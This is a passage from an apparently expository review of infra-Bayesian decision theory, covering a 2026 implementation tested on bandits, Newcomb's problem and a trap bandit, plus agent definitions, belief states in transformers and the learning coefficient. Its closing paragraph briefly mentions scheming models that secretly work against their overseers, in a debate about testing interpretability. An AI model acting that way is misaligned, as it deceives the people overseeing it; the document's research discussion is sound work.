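Aryal and colleagues did this as a project in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, and a workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted their paper. Paul Rapoport mentored the twelve people who share first authorship. The paper reports the first implementation of the theory, and neither of the theory's developers, Kosoy and Appel, is an author.

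The agent stores only the extreme points of each set. The coin from the first section, whose chance of heads p lies between 0.4 and 0.7, shows why this is enough. A bet on heads pays p on average and a bet on tails pays 1 − p. Both are straight lines in p, so each is lowest at one end of the interval, and the agent needs only the values at 0.4 and 0.7.

In an infradistribution, the agent can likewise drop any member whose value is never below that of some other member, and any member that is a weighted average of others. The remaining members are like the corners of a polygon. Appel had already proved in 2020 that the first kind can be dropped, and this theorem directly helped the programmers. The infra-Bayesian update also maps straight lines to straight lines, so it moves the existing corners without creating new ones, and the agent's memory does not fill up as it learns.

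The number of corners can still grow fast with the size of the problem. To mix several sets, the agent takes every combination of one member from each set and averages the members by prior weight. Mixing ten sets with two corners each can produce up to 1,024 corners, and mixing thirty such sets can produce over a billion.

The histories are compact too. For an arm whose reward is either 1 or 0, the agent records only how many times it has pulled the arm and how many of those pulls gave a 1. After 100 pulls, there are 2^100 possible reward sequences but only 101 possible totals. Suppose the agent starts with equal weight on two hypotheses, that the arm's chance of giving a 1 is 0.3 or that it is 0.7, and then two of three pulls give a 1. Each sequence with two 1s has probability 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.063 under the first hypothesis and 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147 under the second. The weights become 0.3 and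 0.7, and the predicted chance of a 1 on the next pull is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58.

But totals are enough only if every round is independent of the others, which is the assumption that misled Gelb's coin learner on the doubling runs. No single distribution in the agent's memory can represent a pattern in the order of the payments. The agent can guard against such patterns only by keeping a range of chances wide enough to cover them.

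The agent chooses from a finite list of policies, some of which randomise. It computes the lower expectation of each, picks the best, draws an action from it, and updates on the result. The program passes the chosen policy to the environment along with the action, so an environment can respond to what the agent was likely to do as well as to what it did. The designer has to write a separate model for each kind of environment. Aryal and colleagues wrote one for bandits and one for problems with a predictor.

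### Two arms with uncertain chances

The first experiment checks the software. The team gave an ordinary Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian agent the same finite list of hypotheses about two arms, with equal weights. The infra-Bayesian agent had only a single measure, so it had no worst case to find, and in theory the two agents should be identical. With the same random seeds, their regret and choices matched exactly in all four environments. This is good evidence that the program handles the Bayesian special case correctly, and the team claims no more than that.

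The second experiment adds Knightian uncertainty. Arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change at every step, perhaps because an adversary sets them, so the agent cannot rely on past rewards. Its lower expectations are 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so it always pulls arm 2.

Each Bayesian agent starts out certain of one corner of the range, for example that arm 1 pays with chance 0.7 and arm 2 with chance 0.4. Some pull arm 1 and do badly when they are wrong. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the whole range would also choose arm 2, since the average chance is 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2. The experiment shows that a Bayesian needs a prior and can choose a bad one, but not that a Bayesian with a sensible prior would do worse than the infra-Bayesian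 agent.

The team reports that the infra-Bayesian agent has the lower worst-case regret. This is correct for the team's ranges, but the maximin rule does not guarantee it, because maximin can lead to a different choice than Pathak's rule of minimising the worst regret. The table compares the team's ranges with an invented pair.

| Range for arm 1 | Range for arm 2 | Always pull | Worst expected reward per pull | Worst regret per pull |
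|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Arm 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Arm 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.5 | Arm 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.5 | Arm 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A maximin agent pulls arm 2 in both cases. With the invented ranges, its worst regret is 0.5 per pull, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior pulls arm 1 and has a regret of at most 0.2. So "worst-case robustness" in the paper's title has to mean a high guaranteed reward. If it meant low worst-case regret, the claim would depend on the ranges the experimenter picks.

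The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn in this experiment either. Like the cautious bettor in the first section, it would stick with its choice no matter how well the alternative paid. The team defends this as correct, since an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its chance of reward as soon as the agent switched. The defence is sound if there may be an adversary. If the arms are two slot machines whose owner never adjusts them, the agent gives up a lot of reward for a precaution it doesn't need.

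### Newcomb's problem

The third experiment uses Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A very accurate predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty otherwise.

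Taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, yet agents that one-box usually leave with far more money. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing because it holds the contents of the box fixed when it compares the two choices, while evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing because it treats the agent's choice as evidence about the prediction.

Kosoy said on AXRP in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind, but the maximin rule alone does not solve them. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the boxes hold the smaller sums that Aryal and colleagues use, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the contents would reason that one-boxing could pay as little as $0 and two-boxing as little as $1, so it would take both boxes and get $1.

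The theory therefore needs a way to rule out cases where the prediction and the policy disagree. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* explains that each policy is written into its own environment, and that the agent should consider only the pairs in which its policy matches the one written in. Kosoy and Appel enforce this with what they call the Nirvana trick, in which an agent that acts against the policy written into an environment receives infinite reward there. Under the maximin rule, the agent judges each policy by its lowest value, so the mismatched pairs don't affect its choice. The lowest value is then 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

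Aryal and colleagues took a more direct route. Their program supplies a separate infradistribution for each policy, and it tells the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy α, which runs from 0.5 for a random guess to 1 for a perfect prediction. If the agent always one-boxes, the predictor foresees this with probability α, and the agent earns 10α on average. If it always two-boxes, the predictor wrongly expects one-boxing with probability 1 − α, and the agent earns

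11(1 − α) + 1 × α = 11 − 10α.

One-boxing and two-boxing earn the same on average when 10α = 11 − 10α, which gives α = 0.55. Above that accuracy, one-boxing earns more. At α = 0.9, for example, it earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 2.

The agent can also randomise. If it one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), and the average reward works out as

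p(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α.

This is linear in p, so the best policy is either to always one-box or to never one-box, except at α = 0.55, where every policy earns 5.5. Over 1,000 simulated episodes at each accuracy, the agent chose the better policy and earned about what the formula gives. The team reports that the same approach finds the best policy in two related games, Death in Damascus and a coordination game. Some versions of these games require the agent to randomise.

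The result confirms that the code does the arithmetic correctly. It is an implementation in the sense defined in the first section, but not a prediction test, since anyone could have calculated the outcome beforehand. The agent has nothing to learn and is uncertain only about chance events, so each policy has a single expected value and the search for a worst case makes no difference. Any agent that can compare whole policies in the same model would make the same choices.

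The abstract also claims that the agent outperforms classical decision theories here. The team supports this with an argument about what a causal decision theorist would do, but its published results compare the agent only with the calculated optimum. An evidential decision theorist would also one-box and earn the same amount. Aryal and colleagues object that it would do so for the wrong reason and can fail in similar problems, but the rewards in this experiment cannot show an agent's reasons.

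In a harder version, the agent would have to discover the predictor for itself. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, part of Gelb's teaching sequence, treats Newcomb's problem as a repeated problem that the agent has to learn about. It covers noisy predictors, a version with two transparent boxes, and other puzzles such as counterfactual mugging. In that puzzle, a predictor asks the agent for money after a coin lands one way. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent, but only if the agent is one that hands over the money when asked.

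Ordinary reinforcement learning has a known weakness in such settings. James Bell and three colleagues proved in 2021 that agents which learn a value for each action can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, meaning ones the agent would still want to follow if it took the resulting predictions as given. One-boxing is not ratifiable when the predictor is accurate, because an agent that assumes the box is already full does better by taking both. The 2026 experiments don't compare such a learner with an infra-Bayesian agent that also has to learn, though that comparison would be informative.

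### The trap bandit

The last experiment comes closest to the agenda's interest in safety. The agent chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000.

Aryal and colleagues do not state the chance of a catastrophe or the number of pulls in each run, but their results imply both. An agent that always chooses the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 per pull, and the infra-Bayesian's regret there reaches 40, which implies 100 pulls. The highest regret in risky worlds is 960, or 9.6 per pull. A catastrophe chance of 0.01 fits this exactly, because the trapped arm is then worth 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 on average, while the other arm is worth 0.3.

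The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky, but assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which. The other agents also assign a probability to the world being risky. Some are greedy and always take the arm with the higher expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, which means they draw one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and take the best action under it. The catastrophe rate in the table appears to be the fraction of runs with at least one catastrophe.

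| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
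| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

A median regret of 9.6 in the risky worlds corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm. The infra-Bayesian agent starts without knowing which arm is which, so it picks one at random. If that arm pays, the agent takes the payment as a sign that this is the better-paying arm, which may be trapped, and switches to the other. In some runs the trapped arm doesn't pay at first, so it looks like the harmless one. In the worst 5% of runs, the agent pulls the trapped arm 15 times or more.

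By contrast, the greedy Bayesian with a low prior on risky worlds looks for the arm that gives rewards more often and stays with it until a catastrophe reveals that the world is risky. At a 0.01 chance of catastrophe per pull, about 63% of 100-pull runs would contain one, close to the 65% that the team observed. The median regret of 609.6 corresponds to between 63 and 64 pulls of the trapped arm.

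This large gap depends on how wrong the rival's prior is. If the probability of a risky world is q, the trapped arm yields an average reward of 0.7 − 10q, against 0.3 for the other arm, so a greedy Bayesian prefers the trapped arm only if q is below 0.04. If it began with q = 0.5, or even 0.1, it would start out avoiding that arm, just as the infra-Bayesian does. The team tested only priors of 0.99 and 0.01, which leaves out the priors an undecided designer would be most likely to choose.

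People sometimes underrate rare disasters, and the designer of an infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage of never having to estimate how rare they are. But the designer still has to think of the disaster. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trapped arm because the team had included risky worlds in its hypotheses, as they had for the Bayesian agents. Every true environment in this experiment lies within both kinds of agents' hypotheses, so the experiment tests what happens when the weights on those hypotheses are wrong. The agenda's main argument for infra-Bayesianism concerns nonrealizable problems, where the true environment is missing from the hypotheses.

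In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian, and the paper describes this as a drawback of Knightian uncertainty. More time would not help, because the agent could learn that the world is safe only by pulling the arm it avoids. It therefore continues to lose 0.4 per pull, or about 400 over 1,000 pulls. The team acknowledges that its agent's regret grows linearly.

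A designer could make the agent less cautious by giving some prior weight to the hypothesis that the world is safe and treating only the rest as Knightian uncertainty. By the same calculation as before, the agent would choose the higher-reward arm only if the Knightian part had a weight below 0.04. The designer would again have to estimate a small probability, which Knightian uncertainty was meant to make unnecessary.

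The experiment's name can also be misleading. The agenda's traps are irreversible, but here an agent that loses 1,000 can still pull either arm afterwards. A bandit has no states, so no action can remove later options.

### The missing rival

In the experiments that compare agents, the "classical RL" of the title consists of small Bayesian learners with a finite list of hypotheses. The team did not run the most obvious competitor, an agent from robust reinforcement learning. Researchers in that field have studied agents that plan for the worst case since at least 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published methods for robust Markov decision processes.

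In such a process, the agent does not know the exact probabilities of moving from one state to the next, only a set U(s, a) that contains them for each state s and action a. In the standard version, nature can choose the worst member of the set separately for each state and action. The agent can then compute the value V of each state from

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′)V(s′) ],

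where r is the immediate reward, s′ runs over the possible next states, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. This is the usual planning equation with one extra minimisation, and for many kinds of set the extra work is modest.

Others have applied the idea to neural networks. In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and his colleagues trained networks to control simulated walking robots while a second network learned to push the robots off balance. Such problems have continuous states and many steps, while the infra-Bayesian agent of 2026 has no states.

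Neither the second experiment nor the trap bandit needs infradistributions to produce its result. Like the infra-Bayesian agent, a robust agent would pull arm 2 in the second experiment because it would compare 0.3 with 0.4. In the trap bandit, once it knew which arm gave a reward more often, it would avoid that arm for the same reason.

Aryal and colleagues say that infra-Bayesianism and robust methods differ in how they represent uncertainty. Robust methods typically assume an environment that does not depend on the agent's policy, which excludes Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesianism adds a prior over several sets and an update rule that tracks rewards on branches that did not occur.

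The coin game from the first section shows how that last feature could matter. Suppose an agent plans with the robust equation above and treats "heads" and "tails" as separate states. Nature can then use the rewards of the COPY environment in one state and those of REVERSE HEADS in the other. After heads, this agent is indifferent, like the one that conditioned each environment separately, and it may end up with the plan that guarantees 0.25 instead of the infra-Bayesian's 0.5.

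Someone could program this game in an afternoon, but the player observes something before choosing, and the 2026 agent can't handle problems with that step. None of the four experiments compares the infra-Bayesian update with a simpler one either. The update is the feature that most clearly separates the theory from older worst-case methods, and its usefulness has therefore not been tested.

### Moving beyond one step

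Theorists have already described much of what a larger program would need. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers supra-MDPs, the theory's version of Markov decision processes, including their optimal policies, proven regret bounds and connection to stochastic games, in which the players' moves decide the next state. In her 2024 thesis, Kosoy suggests a similar extension of her bandit results to processes whose transitions are credal sets instead of single distributions. She notes that an existing theorem about unknown multi-player games can be read as a result about such processes, though its bound grows with the number of states and actions.

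A process with credal sets for transitions closely resembles a robust Markov decision process, so a programmer might be able to reuse existing robust planning methods once the agent has chosen a hypothesis. The infra-Bayesian part of the program would have to choose among the hypotheses and update them, and it would need memory to store many corners.

Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and the use of function approximators such as neural networks as open problems. They wrote in May 2026 that some follow-up work was under way, and they gave priority to multi-step decisions. Two steps would be enough for the coin game, and three agents could play it: one that plans with the robust equation, one that conditions each environment separately, and one that uses the infra-Bayesian update.

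## Whether the theory's objects can be found in trained networks

A program written from the theory's definitions contains a credal set because a programmer put it there. Finding one in a network trained for some other purpose would be more informative. Kosoy expects capable systems to approximate the agents she describes, and Matolcsi doubts it, so examining trained networks could provide evidence for one view or the other. It is fairly clear what to measure for credal sets and the maximin rule, though there is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce either. Nobody knows how to apply the formulas in infra-Bayesian physicalism's definition of an agent to a network.

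### Credal sets

Engineers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each position the network outputs a probability for every possible token. Its loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next.

Suppose half the training sequences record flips of a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads, and the other half a coin with a 0.7 chance. The first flip is heads in 55% of sequences, so a forecast q for heads has an average loss of

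−0.55 ln q − 0.45 ln(1 − q).

The loss is lowest, at 0.688, when the forecast q is 0.55. A forecast of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.734, and a forecast of 0.7 gives 0.738. A single precise forecast minimizes the loss, so a network would not lower it further by also storing the interval from 0.4 to 0.7.

On later flips, the network predicts better if it keeps track of both coins and their weights. After one head, the weights are 0.36 for the first coin and 0.64 for the second, so the best forecast for another head is 0.59. A researcher who found both 0.4 and 0.7 in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a sequence) would also have to look for weights, because the pair with weights is an ordinary Bayesian belief, while a credal set has no weights.

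A network's output alone cannot show whether it is a maximin forecaster, because a maximin forecaster also outputs a single number. If the chance of heads can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, a forecast of 0.5 has the smallest worst-case log loss, 0.693, compared with 0.718 for a forecast of 0.55. Engineers could train a network towards 0.5 by minimising its loss on whichever data source it currently handles worst, but standard pre-training minimises the average loss.

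In the 2025 discussion of heuristic implementations, Wyeth and Demski each described what pre-training produces, and neither description included a credal set. Wyeth guessed that it yields something between two idealised predictors, Solomonoff induction and logical induction. Demski thought a pre-trained network was more like a prior over circuits that training had updated on the data.

Some researchers design networks to output credal sets. In 2025 Kaizheng Wang and colleagues published a "credal wrapper" for image classifiers. It records the lowest and highest probability that any of several trained networks gives to each class, and treats every distribution within those bounds as possible. They reported that the resulting measure of uncertainty was better at flagging images unlike the training data. The same year Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin adapted language models to assign probability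 to sets of tokens as well as to single tokens, which amounts to a kind of credal set. These systems show that networks can output such sets with a reasonable amount of computation. But they are not evidence that training produces credal sets on its own, because the designers chose the format. They also do not choose policies by lower expectation or use the infra-Bayesian update.

### Maximin choices

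A predictor makes no choices, so it gives a researcher little chance to see whether it uses a set of distributions or their average. The difference is easier to see in an agent that bets. In the earlier betting example, the maximin rule scores a bet on heads at 0.4, a bet on tails at 0.3 and an even split at 0.5. An agent that averages over a single distribution must value the split at exactly the average of its values for the two bets. A researcher could offer a trained network many such bets and check which rule fits its choices.

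Economists have done this with people since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion. No single distribution fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. The maximin rule fits both because the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

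A language model that made the same choices might only be repeating what it had read, because its training text probably includes many accounts of Ellsberg's urn. A researcher would need to use unfamiliar problems and get stable answers. *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, a 2025 study by Rui Wang and colleagues, suggests that stable answers may be hard to get. They gave language models questions from economic experiments, with some of the probabilities expressed in words such as "maybe". Prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, did not consistently describe the models' choices, particularly when the wording of the uncertainty varied.

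Stable ambiguity aversion would not be enough to support infra-Bayesianism either, because theories from economics also predict it. In some of them, the agent has an ordinary probability distribution over the possible urns and dislikes variation in expected payoff between them. A researcher would have to show that the agent chooses by the minimum expected payoff over a set of probability distributions, and then that it updates this set on evidence by infra-Bayesianism's rule.

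A theorem about ordinary agents suggests how one might recover such a set from behaviour. Theorists have proved that any agent with low enough regret on a sufficiently varied collection of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and they gave an algorithm that approximates this model from the agent's policy alone. The proof covers environments whose state the agent can fully observe and whose transitions have fixed probabilities. With a similar theorem for credal sets, experimenters would know which choices to offer an agent to recover its ranges of probabilities.

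### Which computations are running

The physicalist definition of an agent applies to programs, so using it on a physical system first requires a way to tell which programs the system is running. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) provides one, called the bridge transform. A table y gives an output for every program on a finite list, and a hypothesis is a joint belief about which table is correct and about the physical state x. This belief can leave much unspecified, including the whole table.

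The bridge transform adds a third item, a set α of tables that always contains the correct one. α represents the information that the physical state contains about the programs. If every table in α gives the same output for a program, the program is running, because its output has affected the physical world. If the tables give different outputs for it, the program may not be running.

A joint distribution over y, α and x is allowed if it passes a test for every rule that replaces one table with another. The test applies the rule, discards the cases in which the new table falls outside α, and ignores α in the rest. What remains must be compatible with the original hypothesis. In other words, changing a mathematical fact that the physical state does not reveal should not contradict the physics.

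An invented example shows the result for a single program that outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.2 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.9 if it is 1. The two distributions overlap by

min(0.2, 0.9) + min(0.8, 0.1) = 0.3.

The probability that the program is not running is at most 0.3, so it is running with probability at least 0.7. If the lamp behaved the same way whatever the program output, the overlap would be 1, and nothing about the lamp would show that the program was running.

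The transform can establish that a computation is running but can never rule one out, because a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on further computations. As a result, running more computations could never make an agent worse off, which Kosoy and Appel named the monotonicity principle. A selfish agent would have to regard death as the worst possible outcome and could never object to extra copies of itself. They called this "an odd state of affairs", since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Marcus Ogren presented new definitions without the requirement in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), and Kosoy considers the problem apparently solved. So the definition that people proposed to test in 2022 has since changed.

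### How the definition scores an agent

An agent G is a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. To evaluate a policy, Kosoy and Appel keep only the cases in which G follows that policy on every real history. A history is real if the universe is running G on each of its earlier stages. Without this condition, the agent would be responsible for copies with false memories, which would make learning impossible. The policy's loss is the highest expected loss over the remaining cases, so the reasoning is again worst-case. Kosoy and Appel described this treatment of counterfactuals as tentative.

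The next step compares G's own policy with random ones. For a utility function U, the agent's intelligence is

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well as G's policy, judged by U).

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the score is 10. If half of them do, it is 1.

The formula needs a utility function, and usually nobody knows what an agent wants. In a talk on her alignment proposal, Kosoy suggested inferring it with

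P(U) ∝ 2^(g(G | U) − K(U)),

where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U. *Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent*, discussed below, gives both formulas. A utility function is likely if it is simple and the agent is good at maximising it.

The formula deals with the old problem that any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Suppose an animal's policy takes 40 bits to describe, and the random policies come from a prior that favours short programs. The prior produces this policy with probability about 2^(−40), so g cannot be much above 40. The contrived utility function also takes about 40 bits to describe, so g − K is roughly 0. If "find food" takes 20 bits to describe and the animal's g for it is 30, then g − K is 10, and the formula makes "find food" about 1,000 times as likely as the contrived function.

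### What can be computed

No program can calculate K(U) for every U, because that would require knowing which shorter programs eventually halt. The simplicity priors over policies and hypotheses cannot be computed in general either, for the same reason. Kosoy and Appel also found no obvious physicalist counterpart of AIXI to serve as an ideal, since the intelligence score is defined only for agents that a computer can run. They expected to be able to prove that programs that search through all policies by brute force can reach arbitrarily high scores.

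With finite lists and known priors, a researcher can in principle compute everything, but the amount of computation grows very quickly. Four programs with one-bit outputs have 16 possible tables, and those have 65,536 subsets that might serve as α. Ten programs have 1,024 tables and 2^1024 subsets, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Random sampling does not make the intelligence score much easier to estimate. If g is 30, only about one random policy in a billion does as well as the agent, so a researcher would have to try billions of them.

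The main simplification is to drop the physics. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a measure called ADAM, which looks for an uncontrived prior and utility function that would make a given policy a good one. Roughly, it counts how many of the bits needed to describe the policy contribute to its success as an agent. ADAM still measures simplicity using shortest programs, which Kosoy eventually wants to replace with something more practical. She knew few of ADAM's properties. She conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two are essentially equivalent. This turned out to be false as stated, though other versions may be true.

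The bridge transform requires a belief about how the physical state would differ if a program had a different output, and more computing power wouldn't give someone studying a neural network that belief. A researcher can change a network's inputs and edit its activations, but cannot make 7 × 8 equal 54 to see what the network would do. The researcher would have to supply the belief, along with the list of programs to look for, and the answer could depend heavily on both.

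*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a rival definition that is easier to test by experiment. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects, and the paper derives an algorithm for discovering agents from this definition. An experimenter could reverse two of a robot's controls, retrain it and see whether its policy changed. This test requires no list of all the programs a system might be running, but by itself it does not show what an agent wants.

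### The 2022 proposal and what came of it

*Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent* was posted on 9 August 2022 by a team at MATS that had a month for the project. The team appears to have been Jeremy Gillen, Thomas Larsen and a third member called James, who wrote a follow-up using the same invented names for their tools. They planned to work through the theory and publish a simpler account of it, then construct model agents on paper and check whether the definition failed for any of them. Finally, they hoped to use the ideas to build a working method of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. They expected the first few attempts to fail and send them back to the theory.

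One commenter liked the idea of testing the theory but wrote, "I do not understand what you actually plan to test." Kosoy welcomed the project but called its scope extremely ambitious. She thought real-world demonstrations would take many people many years. The team answered that it had only toy settings in mind. She advised the team to start with the version without physics and to look for theorems, such as one showing that the utility function of a highly intelligent agent can be inferred almost without ambiguity. She also warned against any implementation that could compete with neural networks.

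She was fairly optimistic that the definition of g was close to correct. She was far from confident in the formula for inferring utility functions, which was her best guess after thinking about it for a short time. If a test failed, the cause might be a hastily chosen formula rather than a flaw in the theory behind it.

The follow-up, *Finding Goals in the World Model*, appeared later that August. It reports in a single sentence that the team implemented a simple example, with very small lists of utility functions, policies and environments, and an agent separate from its environment. It gives no numbers and does not say whether the program inferred the right goals. The example left out the bridge transform, so it did not test the physicalist part of the definition. The forum index *Infra-Bayesianism* lists no later post with results from the project.

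The team planned to search for agents inside a neural network that an AI uses to model the world, but concluded that it was unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running in such a network. Gillen wrote that he now saw much more of the motivation for infra-Bayesian physicalism, which solves this problem in theory. The team also worried that the formula might pick out chess programs, thermometers or evolution, which could have simpler goals than people and score much higher for intelligence. Afterwards, James wanted more empirical tests of the team's definitions, especially on examples that would carry over to neural networks.

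### Why Physicalist Superimitation needs the definition

Kosoy's proposed alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, depends on this definition to identify the user the AI should serve. If the designers instead marked the user by attaching sensors to the user's muscles, the AI might treat the sensors' signals as the thing that matters. The designers would also have to decide where a person's boundary lies, and nobody knows whether to draw it at the muscles, the retina or the surface of the brain. Among the agents that the definition finds under each hypothesis, the AI looks for one in a short, tight loop of cause and effect with itself, such as a person in the same room reading its first outputs. It discards any hypothesis that contains no such user or more than one. It then infers the user's goals as they were before the AI had any influence on them.

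An error in the definition would therefore affect every later step. If the definition failed to recognise people as agents, the AI would discard the true hypothesis. If it counted a thermostat in the room as an agent, the AI might find two users, or the wrong one. Kosoy doesn't know how the definition would apply to humans in practice, and suspects it might treat part of a person's inner mental life as input and output. The protocol depends more on this definition than on infra-Bayesianism's other parts, so the lack of even a small published test of the definition is more serious than the lack of large-scale maximin agents.

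### Belief states in transformers

Researchers have found the objects of other mathematical theories in trained networks. One of these theories concerns hidden Markov models, machines that move at random among hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who knows the machine but sees only the tokens can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden state. Suppose a two-state machine emits a 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.8. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.5 for each state and sees a 1 should raise the probability of A to 0.75. After allowing for a possible move, the probability that the machine is now in A is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

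With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for some machines the points form an intricate fractal. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to predict such a machine's tokens would contain this shape. They trained small transformers, calculated the correct belief for each sequence, and looked for a linear map from the activations to those beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which emerged during training. In another experiment, they chose a machine for which different beliefs can give the same next-token forecast. The network still distinguished those beliefs, presumably because the distinctions help it predict later tokens, though the information was spread over several layers.

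Later work made the predictions more detailed. Bayes' rule works through the tokens in order, while a transformer's attention mechanism handles earlier tokens in parallel. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski, Paul Riechers, Filan (the host of AXRP) and Shai worked out how this difference should distort the beliefs inside a transformer, and found the predicted geometry in trained transformers. The same year Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai studied data that can be described compactly only with the mathematics of quantum states, or something more general, instead of a finite set of ordinary hidden states. Networks trained on that data represented the compact description.

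The measurement was possible because the experimenters chose the machine that produced the data. They could calculate the right belief for every sequence in advance, then use ordinary linear regression to compare it with the network's internal activations. The results so far favour Bayesian beliefs over credal sets, but this was almost inevitable because the training data always came from a fixed random process. The work on quantum descriptions gives some reason to think that researchers could look for other generalisations of probability in the same way. To test for credal sets, they would need a theorem that states which set a network should hold for a given source of data.

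### The local learning coefficient

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, which Kosoy praised for its close links with experiment. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which measures how fast the volume of weights with a loss below some threshold ε shrinks as ε is lowered. If a network had one weight w and a loss of w², the range of weights with a loss below ε would be proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ would be 1/2. If the loss were w⁴, the range would be proportional to ε^(1/4), and λ would be 1/4. The w⁴ minimum is flatter, so it has a lower coefficient and counts as simpler.

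For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the theory implies that the solution with the lowest value of roughly

nL + λ ln n

comes to dominate, where L is the solution's average loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 20, and a specialised one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 50. The general solution wins until n reaches about 31,000, and the specialised one wins after that. The theory therefore predicts sudden changes from simpler to more complex solutions.

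Nobody can calculate λ directly for a large network. In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced a way to estimate its value near a particular set of trained weights, called the local learning coefficient. Their method takes small random steps around those weights and records how much the loss rises on average. They tested it on deep linear networks, where the exact value was already known, and it was accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights.

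Researchers could then compare the predictions with real training. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient to divide the training of small transformers into stages, some of which coincided with new abilities such as continuing a phrase from earlier in the text. In 2025 Liam Carroll and colleagues studied transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. With a moderate variety of training tasks, these networks first find a general method and later replace it with one specialised to those tasks. Carroll and colleagues explained this by the trade-off between loss and complexity, and their estimates of the coefficient supported the explanation. The support is indirect because the theorem describes an ideal Bayesian learner, while real networks learn by gradient descent.

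These successes have not persuaded everyone that the theory will help with safety. In an online exchange, a mathematician who works on it asked a sceptical alignment researcher what would change his mind, and whether a nontrivial result from the theory about how fine-tuning affects a model would be enough if experiments confirmed it. The sceptic answered that interesting predictions, or a notable improvement in forecasting what models do even in some cases, "would be a large update from me". He remained doubtful about methods that rely on a model's internals, partly because nobody has the internals of a scheming model (one that secretly works against its overseers) to test them on. The mathematician conceded that the theory's practical value had yet to be shown.

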